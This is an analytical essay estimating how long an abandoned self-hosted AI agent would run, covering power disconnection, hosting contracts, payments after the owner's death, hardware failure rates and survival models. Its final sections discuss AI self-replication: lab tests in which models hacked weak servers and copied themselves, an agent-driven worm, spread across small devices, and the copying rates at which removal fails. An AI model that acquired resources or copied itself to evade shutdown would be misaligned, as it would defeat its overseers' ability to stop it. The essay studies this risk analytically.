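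Weather can delay the shutoff. Washington, D.C., Maryland and Virginia ban residential disconnections in extreme cold or heat, according to WTOP's *DC area power providers respond to groundbreaking report on electricity shutoffs* (2026). Such a ban might keep an agent running for a few extra days or weeks. Some northern states restrict shutoffs for the whole winter, though often only for certain customers. If the restriction covers an empty house, an agent whose owner stops paying in October might run until April.

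Many smart meters contain a switch that the utility can open remotely, so it can cut power soon after the disconnection notice expires, without sending a technician. Remote switching also makes it cheap to disconnect a customer who owes very little. If someone later paid the bill, the utility could restore power and a machine that restarts by itself would carry on, but an untended machine has nobody to pay its bill.

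EIA began collecting national counts of disconnections in February 2025. Its *2024 Residential Utility Disconnections Report* (2026) covers final notices, disconnections and reconnections for unpaid bills. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, gives a total of 13.4 million residential electricity disconnections in 2024 in its summary of the results. The US has roughly 140 million residential customers, so that is nearly 10 disconnections per 100 customers. The share of homes that lost power this way was lower, because some were disconnected several times.

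Disconnection rates vary widely by state. The Center for Biological Diversity reports that utilities disconnect an average of 2.53% of customers a month in Oklahoma and 1.97% in Texas, or about 30 and 24 disconnections per 100 customers a year. It also says that earlier estimates, which used data from fewer than half the states, were far too low. Twenty-two states don't require utilities to report disconnections.

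These counts mainly show that utilities do carry out shutoffs, millions of times a year. The percentages don't measure the risk for an abandoned machine, because most of the households counted presumably had trouble paying, and many paid later. An agent's risk of disconnection is close to zero while its bills are paid, but once payments stop for good, the utility will eventually disconnect it.

Some local figures come closer to the case of an empty home. WTOP reports that the utility Pepco disconnected 11,880 customers in Washington in 2024, for reasons that included people moving away, and reconnected 6,900. In its Maryland territory, it disconnected 15,100 and reconnected 12,520. Presumably, some of the 7,560 customers not reconnected across the two areas had moved away.

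### When nobody pays for the rack

A colocation customer has less protection, because the contract determines how soon the provider can act on a missed payment. Tier.Net charges in advance on the first of each month and may suspend any or all services as soon as a payment is late. After ten days the customer is in default. The company also holds a security interest in the machine, a legal claim that lasts until the customer pays.

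Centersquare gives customers 30 days to pay each invoice. It may suspend power once a customer has missed two due dates in a row, roughly 60 days after the date of the first unpaid invoice. It may also terminate the order once a payment is ten days late, so the machine could lose power as soon as 40 days after the invoice date. If the owner then leaves the machine in the rack for 30 days after a notice to remove it, it becomes Centersquare's property.

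Other providers have similar rules for equipment that customers leave behind. Under Dacentec's *Terms Of Service (TOS)*, a machine becomes Dacentec's property if nobody claims it within 60 days of the end of the licence. Customers may not remove their equipment while they owe money, so an heir who wanted the agent's files would have to settle the debt first. Law Insider's *Abandoned Equipment* reproduces a clause from the provider Element Critical that treats equipment as abandoned after 30 days and lets the company sell it after another 30 days' notice.

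These clauses describe what a provider may do, and a machine could run for longer if the provider is slow with its paperwork. But the provider has good reason to act promptly, because the machine uses electricity and takes up space that a paying customer could rent.

As long as the bills are paid, automatic renewal can keep an untended machine's contract in force. Tier.Net's contract renews every month unless one side cancels. Centersquare's renews for the length of the original term, so a three-year contract runs for another three years if neither side objects. If the owner pays by a fixed bank transfer, though, every payment after the first annual price increase would be slightly too small.

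### Payments that outlive their owner

An automatic payment can continue after the account holder dies because neither the bank nor the company being paid knows about the death. Nobody seems to have measured how long such payments usually last, but what ends them is fairly clear.

The account may run out of money. Suppose it holds $10,000 and pays $50 a month for electricity, $60 for the internet line and $20 for the hosted model. At $130 a month, the money lasts almost six and a half years. If the account also pays $500 a month for property tax and insurance, it is empty after 16 months. The agent's own electricity hardly affects either result because the household's other bills are much larger.

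Payment cards typically expire after three to five years. This doesn't always stop the payments, since card companies automatically pass the new details to many merchants. Payments may stop sooner if the bank replaces the card after suspected fraud.

When the owner dies, an executor probably settles the estate in most cases. Once the bank learns of the death, it normally freezes any account in the owner's name alone, and the next automatic payment fails. The executor reads the statements and cancels whatever looks unnecessary. A monthly data centre charge is easier to spot than the electricity for a small computer at home, which is part of the household bill. The executor may also keep the power on for months to protect an empty house from frost or burglars.

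Whoever clears the home for a sale or a new tenant will unplug the computer, even if its drive is healthy and there is plenty of money in the bank account. In a rented flat this may happen within two or three months, because the landlord wants the rent. An owned house can stand empty for a year or two while heirs settle the estate. If a spouse stays on and pays the bills from a joint account, the machine may run until its parts fail.

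An owner who has merely lost interest keeps paying the bills without thinking about it, and the agent's run will most likely end when the owner moves house. Roughly 8% of American households move each year, which makes moving a larger hazard than the power supply, motherboard, processor, memory, fans and router put together, whose combined failure rate is about 4.5% a year in a machine's first five years. The owner may plug the machine in again at the new address, but may also realise while packing that nobody needs it.

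The timing of a payment failure is easier to predict than that of a hardware failure. A drive with a hazard of 2% a year might fail in any month, but if an account will be empty in 16 months, nonpayment can't stop the machine before then and will almost certainly stop it soon after. For an agent whose owner has died and left an empty home, the date the money runs out probably matters more than any of the hardware failure rates.

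### Servers that nobody switched off

Companies do leave forgotten machines running. Koomey and Taylor (2015) studied about 4,000 servers in five company facilities over six months of 2014. About 30% were "comatose": they drew power but showed no sign of network traffic, users, connections, memory use or processor activity for six months or more. Koomey and Taylor extrapolated this to 3.6 million comatose servers in the United States and 10 million worldwide, although five facilities are a small sample for such estimates.

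Koomey and Taylor (2017) repeated the measurement in *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, with about four times as many servers in roughly twice as many facilities. In the new facilities, 23% of servers were comatose, and the figure was 25% when the original sample was included. About 30% of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server, were also comatose.

The finding holds only where nobody checks for idle servers. In four of the original facilities, comatose servers fell from 34% to 8% of the total within a year, after the companies saw how many they had. Listing the idle machines was apparently enough to get the companies to remove most of them.

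The definition leaves out the kind of machine that matters here. A forgotten agent that checks a mailbox every ten minutes uses the network all day, so Koomey and Taylor's method would class it as active. The method divides time into quarter-hours and counts a server as active if it did something in at least 5% of them, and this agent would do something in every one. The number of servers that nobody needs could therefore be well above 25%. (The paper gives the number of quarter-hours in six months as 5,760, but that many cover only 60 days, so either the figure is a mistake or the data had large gaps.)

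The studies also can't show how long a forgotten machine lasts. In them, many servers ran for six months without doing anything, but a company paid for the power and staff maintained the building. A home computer whose owner has died has no such support. The facilities weren't a random sample either, since they all used the same firm's monitoring software.

No later count on this scale seems to exist. The nearest recent evidence is Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, which asked operators whether they recorded how heavily their servers were used, data that would help them find such machines. About 42% of operators outside colocation did, but only 22% of colocation providers, because they would have to ask their customers for the data. Most colocation providers therefore can't tell a forgotten machine from a useful one while the customer keeps paying.

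Staff in a company's own data centre may spot a forgotten server by its age. Operators in the survey replace their servers after about 41 months on average, so a machine that missed two rounds of replacement would be noticeably older than those around it. A colocation provider doesn't routinely replace its customers' machines, so a computer whose bills are paid could stay in its rack until it breaks.

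## How long would an untended machine last, with all causes combined?

With middle values for every cause, half of all untended home machines would stop for good within about three and a half years. A server in a colocation facility, with a spare drive and power supply installed, would have a median life of about 12 years if somebody kept paying the rent. Power cuts account for most of the difference.

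### The inputs

Each cell in the table gives a low, middle and high hazard for the first five years, in percent per year. "Measured" figures come from homes, "transferred" figures come from other equipment or from machines in lighter or different use, and "assumed" figures are guesses. The colocated server has no graphics card and calls a hosted model.

| Cause of a permanent stop | Small home computer | Home desktop with graphics card | Colocated server | Basis |
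|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 | 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.5 (mirrored pair) | Transferred from data centres |
| Graphics card | None | 1 / 3 / 7 | None | Transferred from data centres |
| Power supply | 0.5 / 1 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 1 / 2.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.5 (two units) | Transferred from lightly used PCs |
| Motherboard, processor, memory | 1 / 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 4 | Transferred from lightly used PCs |
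| Fans | None | 0.2 / 0.5 / 2 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 1.5 | Assumed, from makers' ratings |
| Router and modem | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | Staff repair it | Measured, for two years |
| Failed restart after a power cut | 0.5 / 15 / 100 | 0.5 / 15 / 100 | 0 / 0.3 / 2 | Cuts measured for homes, restarts assumed |
| **Total** | **3 / 20.5 / 111.5** | **4.2 / 24 / 120.5** | **1.4 / 3 / 8.5** | |

The server has two power cords on separate feeds, so it loses power only if both feeds fail. The middle value assumes this happens once in 20 years, half as often as for a machine with one cord. The low and high values are once in 40 years and once in five years. The restart probability is 99%, 95% or 90%, the same as at home.

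The middle estimate of 95% for restart probability may be too low for a single-board computer, which normally starts whenever it receives power. At 97%, its hazard from failed restarts would fall from 15% to 9% a year.

### Adding the hazards

For the desktop, the middle values add up to

1.5 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 1 + 15 = 24% a year.

If that hazard stays constant, the median life is 0.693 / 0.24, or 2.9 years. The share of machines still running after five years is exp(−0.24 × 5) = exp(−1.2), or 30%. The other rows use the same formulas.

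| Machine | Case | Hazard per year | Median life | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small home computer | Low | 3% | 23 years | 97% | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| | Middle | 20.5% | 3.4 years | 81% | 54% | 36% | 13% |
| | High | 111.5% | 7 months | 33% | 4% | 0.4% | Almost none |
| Home desktop | Low | 4.2% | 17 years | 96% | 88% | 81% | 66% |
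| | Middle | 24% | 2.9 years | 79% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| | High | 120.5% | 7 months | 30% | 3% | 0.2% | Almost none |
| Colocated server | Low | 1.4% | 50 years | 99% | 96% | 93% | 87% |
| | Middle | 3% | 23 years | 97% | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| | High | 8.5% | 8 years | 92% | 77% | 65% | 43% |

The low and high cases are extreme because each sets every input to its best or worst value. A home with ten power cuts a year doesn't necessarily also have a bad graphics card, so most machines should fall well inside the range. A desktop on factory settings is the exception and does worse than the high case.

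A median lifetime of 50 years for a server isn't believable, because it would require a motherboard to be as reliable in its fifth decade as in its first year.

### What wear-out does to the ten-year figure

*Carbon and Reliability-Aware Computing for Heterogeneous Data Centers* (2025) criticises server models that assume a constant failure rate and uses a Weibull curve instead, on the theory that hardware fails mainly through accumulated wear. The share of machines still running is then

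S(t) = exp(−(t/a)^b),

where a is the age by which 63% have stopped, and b sets how fast the hazard rises.

For the desktop, the estimates already made for each part determine a and b. The parts together have a hazard of 9% a year up to age five and 19.5% a year from five to ten. Their accumulated hazard is therefore 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 by year five and 0.45 + 5 × 0.195 = 1.425 by year ten. Doubling the age multiplies (t/a)^b by 2^b, so

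2^b = 1.425 / 0.45 = 3.17, which gives b = 1.66.

Setting (5/a)^1.66 equal to 0.45 then gives an a of 8.1 years.

Failed restarts don't obviously become more common with age, so they keep their constant 15%. The share of desktops still running after ten years is

exp(−0.15 × 10 − (10/8.1)^1.66) = exp(−1.5 − 1.42) = 5%,

compared with 9% without wear-out.

The same method gives the other two rows of the next table. From year five to year ten, the combined hazard of the parts is 10% a year for the small computer and about 7% a year for the server. Nearly all of the server's hazard comes from its motherboard and fans.

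| Machine, middle case | b | a | Median, constant hazard | Median, with wear-out | Running after 10 years, constant | Running after 10 years, with wear-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small home computer | 1.50 | 11.9 years | 3.4 years | 3.5 years | 13% | 10% |
| Home desktop | 1.66 | 8.1 years | 2.9 years | 3.2 years | 9% | 5% |
| Colocated server | 1.85 | 14.8 years | 23 years | 12 years | 74% | 60% |

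Wear-out barely changes the medians of the home machines, because failed restarts stop most of them before their parts are old. The medians rise a little, since a Weibull curve with the same five-year total of failures puts fewer of them in the early years. The server's median falls by half, to 12 years. That estimate depends on how often motherboards and fans fail after year five, and the evidence for that is poor, so the true median could easily be 8 years or 20.

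### A spare part that nobody replaces

The server's two drives hold the same data, so it keeps running after one of them fails. Suppose each drive has a constant hazard h. While both work, the chance that one of them fails is 2h a year, so the first failure comes after 1/(2h) years on average. The remaining drive then lasts another 1/h years on average, which makes

1/(2h) + 1/h = 1.5/h.

The second drive therefore adds only half of one drive's average lifetime. At a failure rate of 4% a year, roughly the average for a hard drive over its first decade, one drive lasts 25 years on average and a pair lasts 37.5.

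| Years | Chance that a single drive has failed | Chance that both drives of a pair have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 18% | 3% |
| 10 | 33% | 11% |
| 25 | 63% | 40% |
| 50 | 86% | 75% |

After five years, the pair is five or six times less likely to have failed than a single drive. After 25 years the difference is small, because in many pairs one drive has died and the other has no backup.

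The same two drives keep data safe far longer in a data centre because staff replace the one that fails. If a replacement arrives within a week on average, the pair loses its data only when the second drive fails before the replacement arrives. By the usual formula, that takes about 16,000 years. The figure is not a literal forecast, but it shows that repair provides nearly all of the protection.

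If the server's two solid-state drives each fail at 1.1% a year, independently of each other, the hazard of losing both averages about 0.06% a year over five years. The table of inputs lists 0.2%, on the assumption that one drive failure in ten destroys both drives, perhaps through a voltage surge or a bug in their shared firmware. If the true share were a third, the hazard would be 0.4%, still well below that of one drive. The hazard for the two power supplies is calculated the same way.

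Mirroring the drives can also add a part that has no spare, because many servers manage their drives through a separate circuit board called a RAID controller. In *Characterizing Cloud Computing Hardware Reliability*, Vishwanath and Nagappan (2010) studied repairs to more than 100,000 Microsoft servers and found that staff replaced 0.7% of these controllers a year. Mirroring lowers the hazard by 0.9 percentage points, so adding a controller would cancel most of the gain. The estimate assumes that the operating system does the mirroring instead.

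Without the second drive and second power supply, the server's hazard would be about 4.6% a year instead of 3%, and 79% of servers would still be running after five years instead of 86%. Redundancy helps a home desktop much less. Mirroring its solid-state drive cuts a little over one percentage point from its 24% annual hazard, which adds about two months to its median running time.

### Which causes matter most

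The next table changes one input at a time for the desktop and leaves the others at their middle values. It assumes constant hazards for simplicity, which gives a baseline median of 2.9 years.

| Input | Low and high values | Median with each |
|---|---|---|
| Power cuts per year | 0.5 and 10 | 6.0 and 1.2 years |
| Restart probability | 99% and 90% | 5.8 and 1.8 years |
| Graphics card | 1% and 7% | 3.2 and 2.5 years |
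| Motherboard, processor, memory | 1% and 4% | 3.0 and 2.7 years |
| Solid-state drive | 0.5% and 3% | 3.0 and 2.7 years |
| Power supply | 0.5% and 2.5% | 2.9 and 2.7 years |
| Fans | 0.2% and 2% | 2.9 and 2.7 years |
| Router and modem | 0.5% and 2% | 2.9 and 2.8 years |

Even if none of the desktop's parts ever failed, its median life would be only 4.6 years, because failed restarts alone have a hazard of 15% a year. The drive's failures are the best documented, but they have little effect on the result. Siemroth and Park estimate that the hazard of Seagate hard drives fell by 10 to 11% with each later year of installation, and that of Western Digital drives by about 17%. If solid-state drives improved as quickly, a desktop bought today would last hardly any longer because of it.

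An owner who tests the restart thoroughly and gets it to work 99% of the time lowers the total hazard from 24% to 12% a year. Failed restarts and the graphics card then each cause permanent stops at a rate of 3% a year, and the condition of the parts starts to matter.

In the colocated server, the motherboard, processor and memory account for two of the three percentage points of annual hazard. Lowering their combined hazard to 1% would raise the median, before accounting for wear-out, from 23 to 35 years. Raising it to 4% would cut the median to 14 years.

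### With and without a cut-off for unpaid bills

If no one adds money for the bills, the machine's chance of still running follows the hardware estimate until the money runs out, then drops to zero within a few weeks or months.

The table applies the two dates from the $10,000 account example, 6.4 years and 16 months, to all three machines. It includes wear-out and omits the short delay before disconnection.

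| Machine, middle case | Median, bills always paid | Median, money lasts 6.4 years | Median, money lasts 16 months | Still running when 16 months are up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small home computer | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 1.3 years | 79% |
| Home desktop | 3.2 years | 3.2 years | 1.3 years | 78% |
| Colocated server | 12 years | 6.4 years | 1.3 years | 98% |

If the money lasts 6.4 years, that limit makes little difference to how long the home machines run, since only about a fifth of the desktops and a quarter of the small computers last that long. But 79% of the servers would still be working when the money ran out, so most of them would stop for lack of money, however reliable the hardware.

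An owner who has merely lost interest in the machine still has an 8% chance of moving house each year. If every move ended the run, the desktop's median run time would fall from 2.9 to 2.2 years, not counting wear-out.

### Small devices that volunteers plugged in and forgot

The closest real test comes from RIPE Atlas, a network of small devices called probes that measure internet connections. RIPE NCC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions, sends them to volunteers, who mostly plug them in at home. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (Nosyk, Tashiro and colleagues, 2025) describes the hardware as "install-and-forget". A probe resembles the small home computer in the estimate, but it has no fan, and the first two versions have a little built-in flash memory instead of a drive.

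The project's staff have counted the surviving probes of these two versions several times. *V5 probes* (Kisteleki, 2022) gives the peaks and the 2022 figures, and *Another Look at RIPE Atlas Probe Lifetimes* (Wilhelm, 2016) gives the 2016 figures. A reply to Moyle-Croft (2019) in *Happy 8th Birthday Probe 1046* gives rough figures for 2019. The latest count is in a message that David (2024) answered on the project's mailing list. The yearly losses are calculated from these numbers.

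| Date | Version 1 connected | Loss per year since the last count | Version 2 connected | Loss per year since the last count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (2012 and 2013) | 1,000 | | 1,800 | |
| July 2016 | 822 | 5% | 1,453 | 7% |
| May 2019 | 500 | 18% | 1,000 | 13% |
| October 2022 | 440 | 4% | 690 | 11% |
| November 2024 | 320 | 15% | 450 | 20% |

From peak to 2024, the losses average 9% a year for version 1 and 12% for version 2. The peaks undercount the probes, because some volunteers had stopped before others joined. By July 2016, 1,300 version 1 probes and 2,457 version 2 probes had connected at least once. Measured from those totals, the losses are about 11% and 14% a year.

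These losses are well below the 20.5% a year estimated for a small home computer. This may be partly because little can go wrong when a probe starts up, as it has no password prompt, firmware menu or separate agent to launch. Many probes are also in countries such as Germany, where the power rarely fails. If the small computer had one power cut every two years instead of three a year, its hazard would be 8% a year for the first five years and 12.5% a year for the next five, which fits the probes quite well. The counts don't show how much of the difference comes from reliable restarts and how much from reliable power, but they make a median of six or seven years plausible for a simple device in a place with reliable power.

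Annual losses of version 2 probes also rise with age, from 7% to 20%, as they would if parts were wearing out. The number of version 1 probes instead dropped sharply around 2017 and then held nearly steady for years, so something other than age probably removed many of them at once.

People ended some of these records and extended others. RIPE Labs' *Update on Atlas Probe Lifetimes* (2017) says that some hosts may have lost interest and unplugged their probes, or given up after a fixable fault. Wilhelm also found that about 20% of the older probes had at some point been offline for 100 days or more before coming back. Somebody may well have repaired them. By 2024 the staff were asking hosts to revive dead probes. An untended agent gets no such help, so faults would stop it more often. Its risk of being unplugged depends on who else lives in the house.

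Version 3 of the probe, which stores its data on a USB stick, did worse. At the end of July 2016, Wilhelm checked probes that had first connected in the second half of 2015. Of those with a SanDisk stick, 66% were still connected and 22% had been offline for more than 90 days, which the project counts as abandoned. Of those with a Verbatim stick, 39% were connected and 41% were abandoned. The devices were otherwise alike, so cheap removable storage can apparently nearly double the losses within a year. An agent that runs from a memory card could face a similar risk, and the estimate for the small computer would then be too optimistic because it assumes a solid-state drive.

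### Home computers in SETI@home

A much larger record comes from SETI@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers' spare time to the search for radio signals from other civilisations. *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* (Heien, Kondo and Anderson, 2010) covers 2.7 million of these computers and defines a computer's lifetime as the time between its first and last contact with the project. The lifetimes fit a Weibull curve with a b of 0.58 and an a of 135 days, which gives a median of 72 days, with 17% of computers still taking part after a year and 1% after five.

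Home computers don't break often enough for hardware failure to explain why most of these records ended. Most of the volunteers presumably uninstalled the program or bought a new computer. An earlier paper, *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* (Anderson and Fedak), found a mean lifetime of only 91 days, but notes that this is too short because resetting the program makes one computer look like two and because the calculation left out computers that were still active. The average computer also had the program running only 81% of the time, so many of them weren't always on.

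SETI@home therefore can't test the hardware estimate, but its curve has a b below 1, which means that the hazard falls with time. A computer that had taken part for a year was about a third as likely to drop out in the following week as one that had taken part for a month.

### Servers that nobody repaired

Vishwanath and Nagappan's study is close to the colocation case because they also considered what would happen if nobody repaired a server and its first fault ended its life. About 8% of servers had a first fault each year. Hard drives caused 70% of those faults, RAID controllers 6%, memory 5% and everything else 18%. The servers had four drives on average, which explains much of the drives' share. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives a similar rate for storage servers, 3.9 to 8.3% a year.

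Memory and "everything else" come to 1.8% a year (8% × 0.23). The estimated hazard for the matching parts of a colocated server with one power supply is 3.2%, which may be somewhat too pessimistic. However, about 90% of Microsoft's servers were less than four years old, and the study doesn't show how reliable ten-year-old motherboards are.

In its Natick project, Microsoft also sealed servers in a nitrogen-filled capsule and left them untouched under water for two years. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that less than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. That is below even the low estimate for a colocated server. The paper attributes the result to the nitrogen and to the absence of people who bump machines or pull cables. An abandoned machine in a spare room runs in ordinary air, but it may still benefit from being left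 alone.

### Causes that strike together

Adding hazards assumes that each part fails independently of the others and of power problems. El-Sayed and Schroeder (2013), in *Reading between the lines of failure logs*, tested this with nine years of records from ten computer clusters at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the month after a power problem, a machine was 5 to 10 times as likely as usual to have a hardware failure. After outages, power supplies and main circuit boards failed at 16 to 20 times their rate in an ordinary month. Processors showed no clear increase in failures.

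Suppose a home desktop's parts fail at five times their normal rate in the month after each of three power cuts a year. With the other nine months at the normal rate, the average over the year is (9 + 3 × 5)/12, or twice the normal rate. The parts' yearly failure rate rises from 9% to 18%, the total from all causes rises from 24% to 33%, and the median survival time falls to 2.1 years. This may exaggerate the effect, since many of the hardware failures at Los Alamos were memory or processor errors that a reboot can clear. But the failure rates used for drives and graphics cards come mostly from data centres with steady power, so they leave out most of whatever damage a bad grid does.

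A failing part can also damage others. In a mailing-list thread that Keck (2025) started about a dead Atlas probe, another host describes one that drew its power from a computer's power supply. The power supply had run continuously since 2006, and its fan stuck and had to be poked to turn. After 11 years the probe stopped working, and its owner later discovered that the power supply had a hidden fault. He couldn't tell whether the low voltage had damaged the probe or the probe's memory had worn out.

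Shared causes of failure are a bigger problem for the estimates that rely on spares. Two drives in one case are exposed to the same heat and dust and often come from the same production batch, so the calculation for a mirrored pair is too optimistic unless it includes shared failures.

### Differences between homes

The estimate assumes that all machines of a type have the same hazard, but homes differ a great deal. In early 2017, 69% of the Atlas probes with SanDisk sticks in Japan were connected (78 of 113), compared with 24% in Iran (29 of 122). RIPE Labs considers hardware alone unlikely to have caused such a large difference.

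This kind of variation changes the curve even if the average is right. Suppose a third of desktops have a hazard of 6% a year, a third 24% and a third 42%. The average is still 24%.

| Still running after | All homes alike | Three kinds of home |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30% | 39% |
| 10 years | 9% | 22% |
| 20 years | 0.8% | 10% |

After ten years, most of the surviving machines are in the safest homes, so the average hazard has dropped from 24% to 9% a year even though no machine has become more reliable. The dropout rate in SETI@home could have fallen for the same reason, with casual volunteers leaving early and committed ones staying.

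The table leaves out wear-out, which would greatly reduce the 20-year figures. Still, a few machines should last much longer than the median. In February 2024, Nosyk and colleagues found 96 Atlas probes still active that had first connected in 2010, a few of them with more than 13 years of total running time. The staff had expected the early probes to last perhaps a couple of years. Grundemann, who describes hosting a probe as plugging in a small device and forgetting about it, received a message saying his had reached 12 years of operation with 89.69% uptime. It was therefore offline for about 15 months in total, so it must have stopped and come back, perhaps many times.

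## Would copies or replacement hardware lift the limit?

A self-hosted agent is a program and some files, so it can run on another computer. The median of about three years for a home desktop therefore limits the agent only if nobody, including the agent itself, ever copies it or replaces the machine.

### Two views of attrition

At most about one in ten untended home machines is estimated to last a decade, so most agents abandoned on them should disappear in that time too, unless they copy themselves. Nobody seems to have argued this at length in print. Some security experts doubt that agents could copy themselves easily. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious.

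The opposing view is that although individual machines fail, an agent that can reach new ones may outlast them all. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described this danger in 2024 as "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) adds that stopping such an agent means disabling every copy.

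*Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, applies the argument to OpenClaw. OpenClaw agents differ from one another in about 50 kilobytes of text, and anyone can download the rest. On a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, that text would upload in 0.04 seconds, while the largest model that Air and colleagues copied, at 119 gigabytes, would take 26 hours. The experts' objection about size therefore holds for an agent that carries its own model, but it hardly applies to one that calls a hosted model. A copy of the second kind needs a paid account instead.

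The disagreement is mostly about how often a working machine leads to another one.

### Ten machines and no new copies

Suppose an owner sets up the same agent on n machines and never adds another. Each has a hazard h of 0.25 a year, close to the middle estimate for a desktop. As with a mirrored pair of drives, the average waits between stops add up, from 1/(nh) years for the first stop to 1/h for the last machine running alone. The mean time until the last one stops is

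(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / h.

For ten machines this is 2.93 / 0.25, or 11.7 years, which is less than three times the 4 years for one machine because all ten age at once. If the owner could switch each one on only when the previous one stopped, and the spares didn't deteriorate in storage, the ten would last 40 years in total.

| Machines | Mean time until the last stops | Median | Median with wear-out |
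|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 | 11.7 years | 10.8 years | 9.4 years |
| 100 | 21 years | 20 years | 15 years |
| 1,000 | 30 years | 29 years | 20 years |

The last column uses the desktop's wear-out curve. On that curve, ten times as many machines add only about five years.

These figures assume that the machines stop independently, but ten computers in one building can burn in one fire or lose power because of one unpaid bill. Drives from one batch can share a defect, as thousands of Titan's graphics cards shared failing resistors. Ten agents that use one account with a model provider all stop when the provider closes that account.

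Suppose that 5 of the 25 percentage points come from a cause that stops every machine at once. If c is the hazard of that shared cause and P is the chance that the machines all stop separately before it strikes, the mean time until nothing is running is

(1 − P) / c.

With ten machines, P is 50% and the mean is 10 years. With a thousand, P is 16% and the mean is 17 years, down from 30. Adding more machines can't raise the mean above 1/c, which is 20 years.

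### When machines make new copies

Now suppose that each working machine also produces new working copies at an average rate of b a year. Starting from one machine, the expected number after t years is

exp((b − h)t).

The population grows on average when b is greater than h. With h at 0.25, that requires only a little more than one successful copy per machine every four years.

Even then, the line may die out, because the first machine can stop before it has made a copy. Let q be the chance that a line starting from one machine eventually dies out. The next thing to happen is either a stop, with probability h/(b + h), or a copy, with probability b/(b + h). After a copy there are two lines, and both have to die out, so

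q = h/(b + h) + q² × b/(b + h).

If b is greater than h, the answer is q = h/b. Otherwise the line always dies out.

| Copies per machine per year | Chance that the line dies out | Expected machines after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12 |
| 1 | 25% | 1,800 |

Copying below the threshold still makes a line last longer. At 0.2 copies a year, it lasts eight years on average instead of four. Starting with more machines also helps, because the agent dies out only if every line does. At 0.3 copies a year, the lines from ten starting machines all die out only 16% of the time.

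Shared causes of failure undermine this result too. A thousand copies that depend on one account are no safer from its closure than a single machine. Growth in the number of copies must also slow as suitable computers run out.

### Tests of self-copying

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the separate skills that self-copying would need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 simplified tasks, on which the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

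Other researchers tested the whole process. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that AI systems made complete copies of themselves. Air and colleagues put the success rate at 70% for one open-weight model, which already had access to the target machine.

Air and colleagues removed this advantage in tests published in May 2026 by making the models first break into deliberately weak servers. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so it copied another company's open-weight model. Qwen3.6-27B, which NVIDIA suggests for home desktops, copied itself in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In one trial, after a single instruction, it spread from a server in Canada to others in the United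 States, Finland and India in under three hours.

The targets had none of the usual defences, and the researchers told the models where to find them. Each target also needed a powerful graphics card, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable targets would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built that runs its model on the machines it takes over. About 37% of its attacks succeeded overall, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 467*. The worm ran only on a test network, and its designers supplied tools for the copying step.

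In October 2026, Anthropic reported tests on much cheaper hardware, a simulated network of eight small devices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, while smaller models completed only individual steps. Anthropic expects a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

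Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, told them to spread and given them targets that required no password. That is a strong reason not to treat the trials as a simulation of a real outbreak, but the trials still measure whether a model can carry out the spread when someone asks it to.

According to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. If that one server had failed, the spreading would have stopped.

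Anthropic also ran a model across 15 real television boxes at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 300-token answer would take 13 minutes. Splitting a model this way also makes it fragile, because it needs every box to work. If each box had a hazard of 5% a year, the group's hazard would be 75% a year, and its median life would be 11 months unless it could replace lost boxes.

### From a success rate to a copying rate

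None of these tests measures b, which is the success rate per attempt multiplied by the number of suitable targets an agent finds in a year. With one target a year and a 33% success rate, b would be 0.33, which is above the threshold of 0.25, but the line of copies would still die out about three times in four. Later copies may also do worse. In Air and colleagues' tests of a larger Qwen model, success fell from 19% on the first target to 9% and 6% on the next two. At 6%, each machine would need more than four targets a year for b to reach the threshold.

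Those are small numbers for a program that runs all day. If an agent can find targets at all, hardware failure alone is unlikely to keep b below the threshold.

Anthropic's projection is far above it. Nolan reports that the company expects infected devices to double every few days. Doubling every three days means a b of about 85 a year, so a hardware hazard of 0.25 is negligible. To stop the growth, people would have to remove each copy within about four days on average. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, and the owner of a television box might never notice one.

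Removal doesn't always last. *Personality self-replicators* gives the example of Emotet, a malware family whose servers police seized in an eight-country operation in 2021. It was spreading again within a year. The essay also says that server companies, model providers and payment services can each cut off agents that use hosted models. An agent that can switch to an open-weight model or another host is harder to stop.

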